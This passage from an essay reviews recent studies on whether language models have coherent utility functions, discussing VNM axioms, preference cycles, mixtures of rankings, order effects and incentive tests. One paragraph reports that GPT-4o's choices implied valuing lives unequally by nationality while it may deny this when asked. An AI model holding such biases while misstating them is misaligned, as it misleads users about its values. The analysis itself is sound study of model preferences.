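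Mazeika and colleagues also offer evidence for a realist reading. In the larger models, they could predict an outcome's utility almost as well from the model's internal activity as from its choices. The largest models also named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The first result shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it to decide. The second extends beyond choices between "A" and "B", but it still concerns what a model says it would choose.

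The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference if asked directly. An as-if theorist needn't account for the denial, because the utility function is only meant to describe the choices, but a realist has to say whether the choices or the denial reflects what the model values, if either does.

### Offering a model what it prefers

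Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a language model's preferences affect what it does when it isn't choosing between outcomes. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. These correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. This is good evidence that the models' preferences are nearly transitive, but it isn't evidence for independence or continuity, because the models chose between outcomes, not gambles.

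The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese into English. The instructions described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome near the top in one version of the instructions and near the bottom in the other. Three other language models judged which piece of work was better without knowing which version had produced each piece. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the instructions in other ways, to make sure that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference.

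| Instructions compared | How often the first did better |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance, given a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The appeal to try hard improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. Their work got worse when the sponsor would fund harmful causes, so they were taking into account what it would fund.

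None of this violates an axiom. The models may not have been disposed to treat writing a good essay as a way to bring about what they preferred, and they may not have believed the sponsor was real. The as-if theorist can keep the fitted function as a summary of one kind of choice. The result is more of a problem for a realist, who expects the same utilities to influence different kinds of behavior. If we offered Ann a trip she seemed to want badly as a reward for writing a good essay, and she tried no harder than she did for a trip she disliked, we would start to doubt that she wanted it.

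### What the axiom scores measure

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, think that we can observe a model's utilities directly, as the scores it gives to possible answers. They asked twelve models to choose between investments, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The model had to answer with one token. If the scores for answering "A" and "B" are s(A) and s(B), the odds of "A" against "B" are

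P(A) / P(B) = exp((s(A) − s(B)) / τ),

where τ is a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If A's score is higher by 1.1, the model picks A about 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 90% at a temperature of 0.5. This is exactly the formula that economists have long used for people whose choices vary at random around their utilities. For people they have to estimate the utilities, but for models with public weights Buchanan and Foster could read the scores. (For the others, they estimated them from repeated answers.)

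The formula alone doesn't show that a model has preferences, though. The model also scores possible next tokens when it continues a nursery rhyme, but we wouldn't conclude from this that it prefers "lamb" to "goat". We need to know whether the scores depend on the investments themselves or just on the wording of the question.

Buchanan and Foster tested six conditions. The models scored perfectly or nearly perfectly on transitivity, on preferring more return and less risk, and on responding smoothly to small changes in either. They did worst on two tests of whether irrelevant features of the menu affected their answers. Moving an investment to another place on the list could change its score, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, so the effect mattered only when the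 model was close to indifferent.

Some of these conditions share names with the VNM axioms but test different things. "Independence of irrelevant alternatives" is about adding options to a menu, whereas the VNM independence axiom is about mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery. "Continuity" here means a smooth response to small changes, and "completeness" means that the model answers with a letter on the menu rather than another token. A model with a preferential gap between two investments would pass this completeness test by naming either letter.

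In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on all four VNM axioms. The models satisfied the axioms more often when they could write out their reasoning before answering. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3, a small model, chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected money, as if its utility were the number of dollars. When told to show fear, it never gambled. All of Buchanan and Foster's models, by contrast, were averse to risk when they had to answer with a single token. The two studies used different models and tasks, so we can't compare their results directly, but they make it doubtful that a model has a single attitude to risk that holds under all instructions. Someone who keeps the as-if view may need one utility function for a model that answers at once and another for the same model after it has reasoned.

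### Cycles and averages

When a model's answers form a cycle, Mazeika and colleagues treat the cycle as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this explanation on seven models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. Chawla and colleagues asked about every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

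Suppose a model has a single ranking and the noise is independent and equally large for every item. If it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this rule far more than chance would explain, even when Chawla and colleagues looked only at questions with the same wording and order.

Many of these violations don't refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it lets the noise differ from one outcome to another. If outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a spread of 3 for A and 0.5 for B and C, the fitted model predicts that B is chosen over C about 92% of the time but A over C only about 74% of the time, even though it has a single ranking. But it can't produce a real cycle, because with bell-curve noise the outcome with the higher average is always chosen more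 than half the time, whatever the spreads. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B showed such a cycle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of transitive rankings can produce answers that look cyclic, like Felix's. Suppose a model draws one of three rankings at random each time it answers: apples above oranges above bananas, oranges above bananas above apples, or bananas above apples above oranges. It then picks apples over oranges, oranges over bananas, and bananas over apples, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the number of rankings needed ranged from one for Google's Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

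They suggest that a model contains many perspectives, because its training text comes from millions of people with incompatible values. This may be true of the car dilemmas. But it also took nearly five rankings to explain how one model, OLMo 3 7B, answered questions about which of two cities has more people. Those questions have correct answers, so the extra rankings presumably reflect different ways of getting them wrong. So even if a mixture of rankings predicts a model's answers well, that isn't enough to show that the model has several sets of values.

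Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each about someone violating a moral principle such as loyalty, fairness or not hurting people, and asked which violation was worse. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, there were 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 altogether.

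In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking of the principles agreed with the model's more frequent answer on every pair. The model followed such a ranking at least 90% of the time in only 8 sets. A mixture of rankings could fit its answers in 13. The first figure can be higher than the last because a model's more frequent answers can agree with a single ranking even when no mixture fits. For example, if a model always picks x over y and y over z, every ranking in the mixture must put x above z, so a mixture fits only if the model also always picks x over z. If it picks x over z only 60% of the time, no mixture fits, but its more frequent answers still agree with the ranking x, y, z.

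The rankings also changed with severity, which may be reasonable. A serious act of disloyalty can be worse than a slight injury even if a slight act of disloyalty is better than a serious injury. These are different outcomes, so ranking them this way violates no axiom. A ranking that changes with the order of the stories is harder to defend. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. At one level of severity, xAI's Grok ranked causing physical harm as the worst violation when the stories came in one order and as the second least bad in the other. We could make the order part of the outcome, as we did with the fruit Felix had refused, but then we could no longer use the function to tell how the model ranks moral principles.

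When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and these rankings were nearly the same. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders, so a smooth overall ranking in their data may hide similar reversals. However, Wasson and colleagues measured the probabilities of the first token, before the models could reason, and reasoning improved the results of Tak and colleagues.

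### Steady answers can still be incoherent

Whether a model gives the same answer every time is separate from whether its preferences satisfy the VNM axioms, though people sometimes call a model incoherent because its answers vary. A model that always chose among fruits as Felix does would give the same answers every time, but no utility function over the three fruits would fit its choices. A model that was indifferent between two fruits could pick either at random without violating any axiom. Setting the temperature close to zero makes a model's answers vary less but can't remove a cycle from the answers it most often gives.

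In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge how much something is worth to a user. Some software uses such models to choose for people. The model reads a description of the user's preferences and then answers two kinds of question about flights, apartments or hotels. In the first, it estimates the most she would pay for an item. In the second, it estimates how much the price of one offer would have to change to make her indifferent between it and another offer.

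Suppose a model answers, on average, that a traveler would pay up to $300 for a morning flight and $400 for an evening one, and the airline charges $250 for the morning flight and $300 for the evening one. The morning flight then leaves her $50 better off and the evening flight $100, so the evening price could rise by $50 before she was indifferent between them. If we ask the model how much the evening price could rise and its average answer is $20, its answers are inconsistent. The closest fit values the flights at $310 and $390, which misses each of the three averages by $10. Asking a thousand more times would give us more accurate averages but wouldn't remove the inconsistency.

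Ford and colleagues therefore divide each answer into the part that the best-fitting utilities imply, a persistent discrepancy, and noise that averages to zero. Across six models they found large persistent discrepancies, especially between the two kinds of question. A model could have these discrepancies even if it ranked all the flights transitively, because the test concerns amounts of money as well as order. The test also assumes that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. This is reasonable for a cheap flight, but less so for an apartment that takes half of someone's income, since each dollar may matter more to them once they have paid the rent. The questions include no gambles, so the test can't show whether the models satisfy independence.

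Mazeika and colleagues come closer to confusing variance with coherence when they measure completeness. They count a model's preferences as more complete when it picks the same outcome consistently across repetitions and orders of presentation, though they call this only a proxy. An agent that is exactly indifferent between two outcomes can satisfy completeness but would score badly on this measure. An agent with a preferential gap between them could score well if it habitually picked one.

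Forced choice makes gaps like these almost impossible to detect. If a model has to answer "A" or "B" and its answers split evenly between the egg and the album, it may be indifferent, have a gap like Clara's, or always pick whichever option comes first. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose in difficult moral cases, and may say they are picking at random. Their statistical model treats such answers as coin tosses, which is sensible for predicting choices but gives no way to tell a gap from indifference.

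We could look for gaps by adding a small improvement, as we did with Clara's dollar. Suppose a model split its answers evenly between the egg and the album with or without the dollar, but always took the dollar when nothing else changed. The method of Mazeika and colleagues couldn't fit those answers, just as no single utility function fits Clara's choices. But if the experimenter never asked about the dollar, a single utility function would fit the model's answers perfectly.
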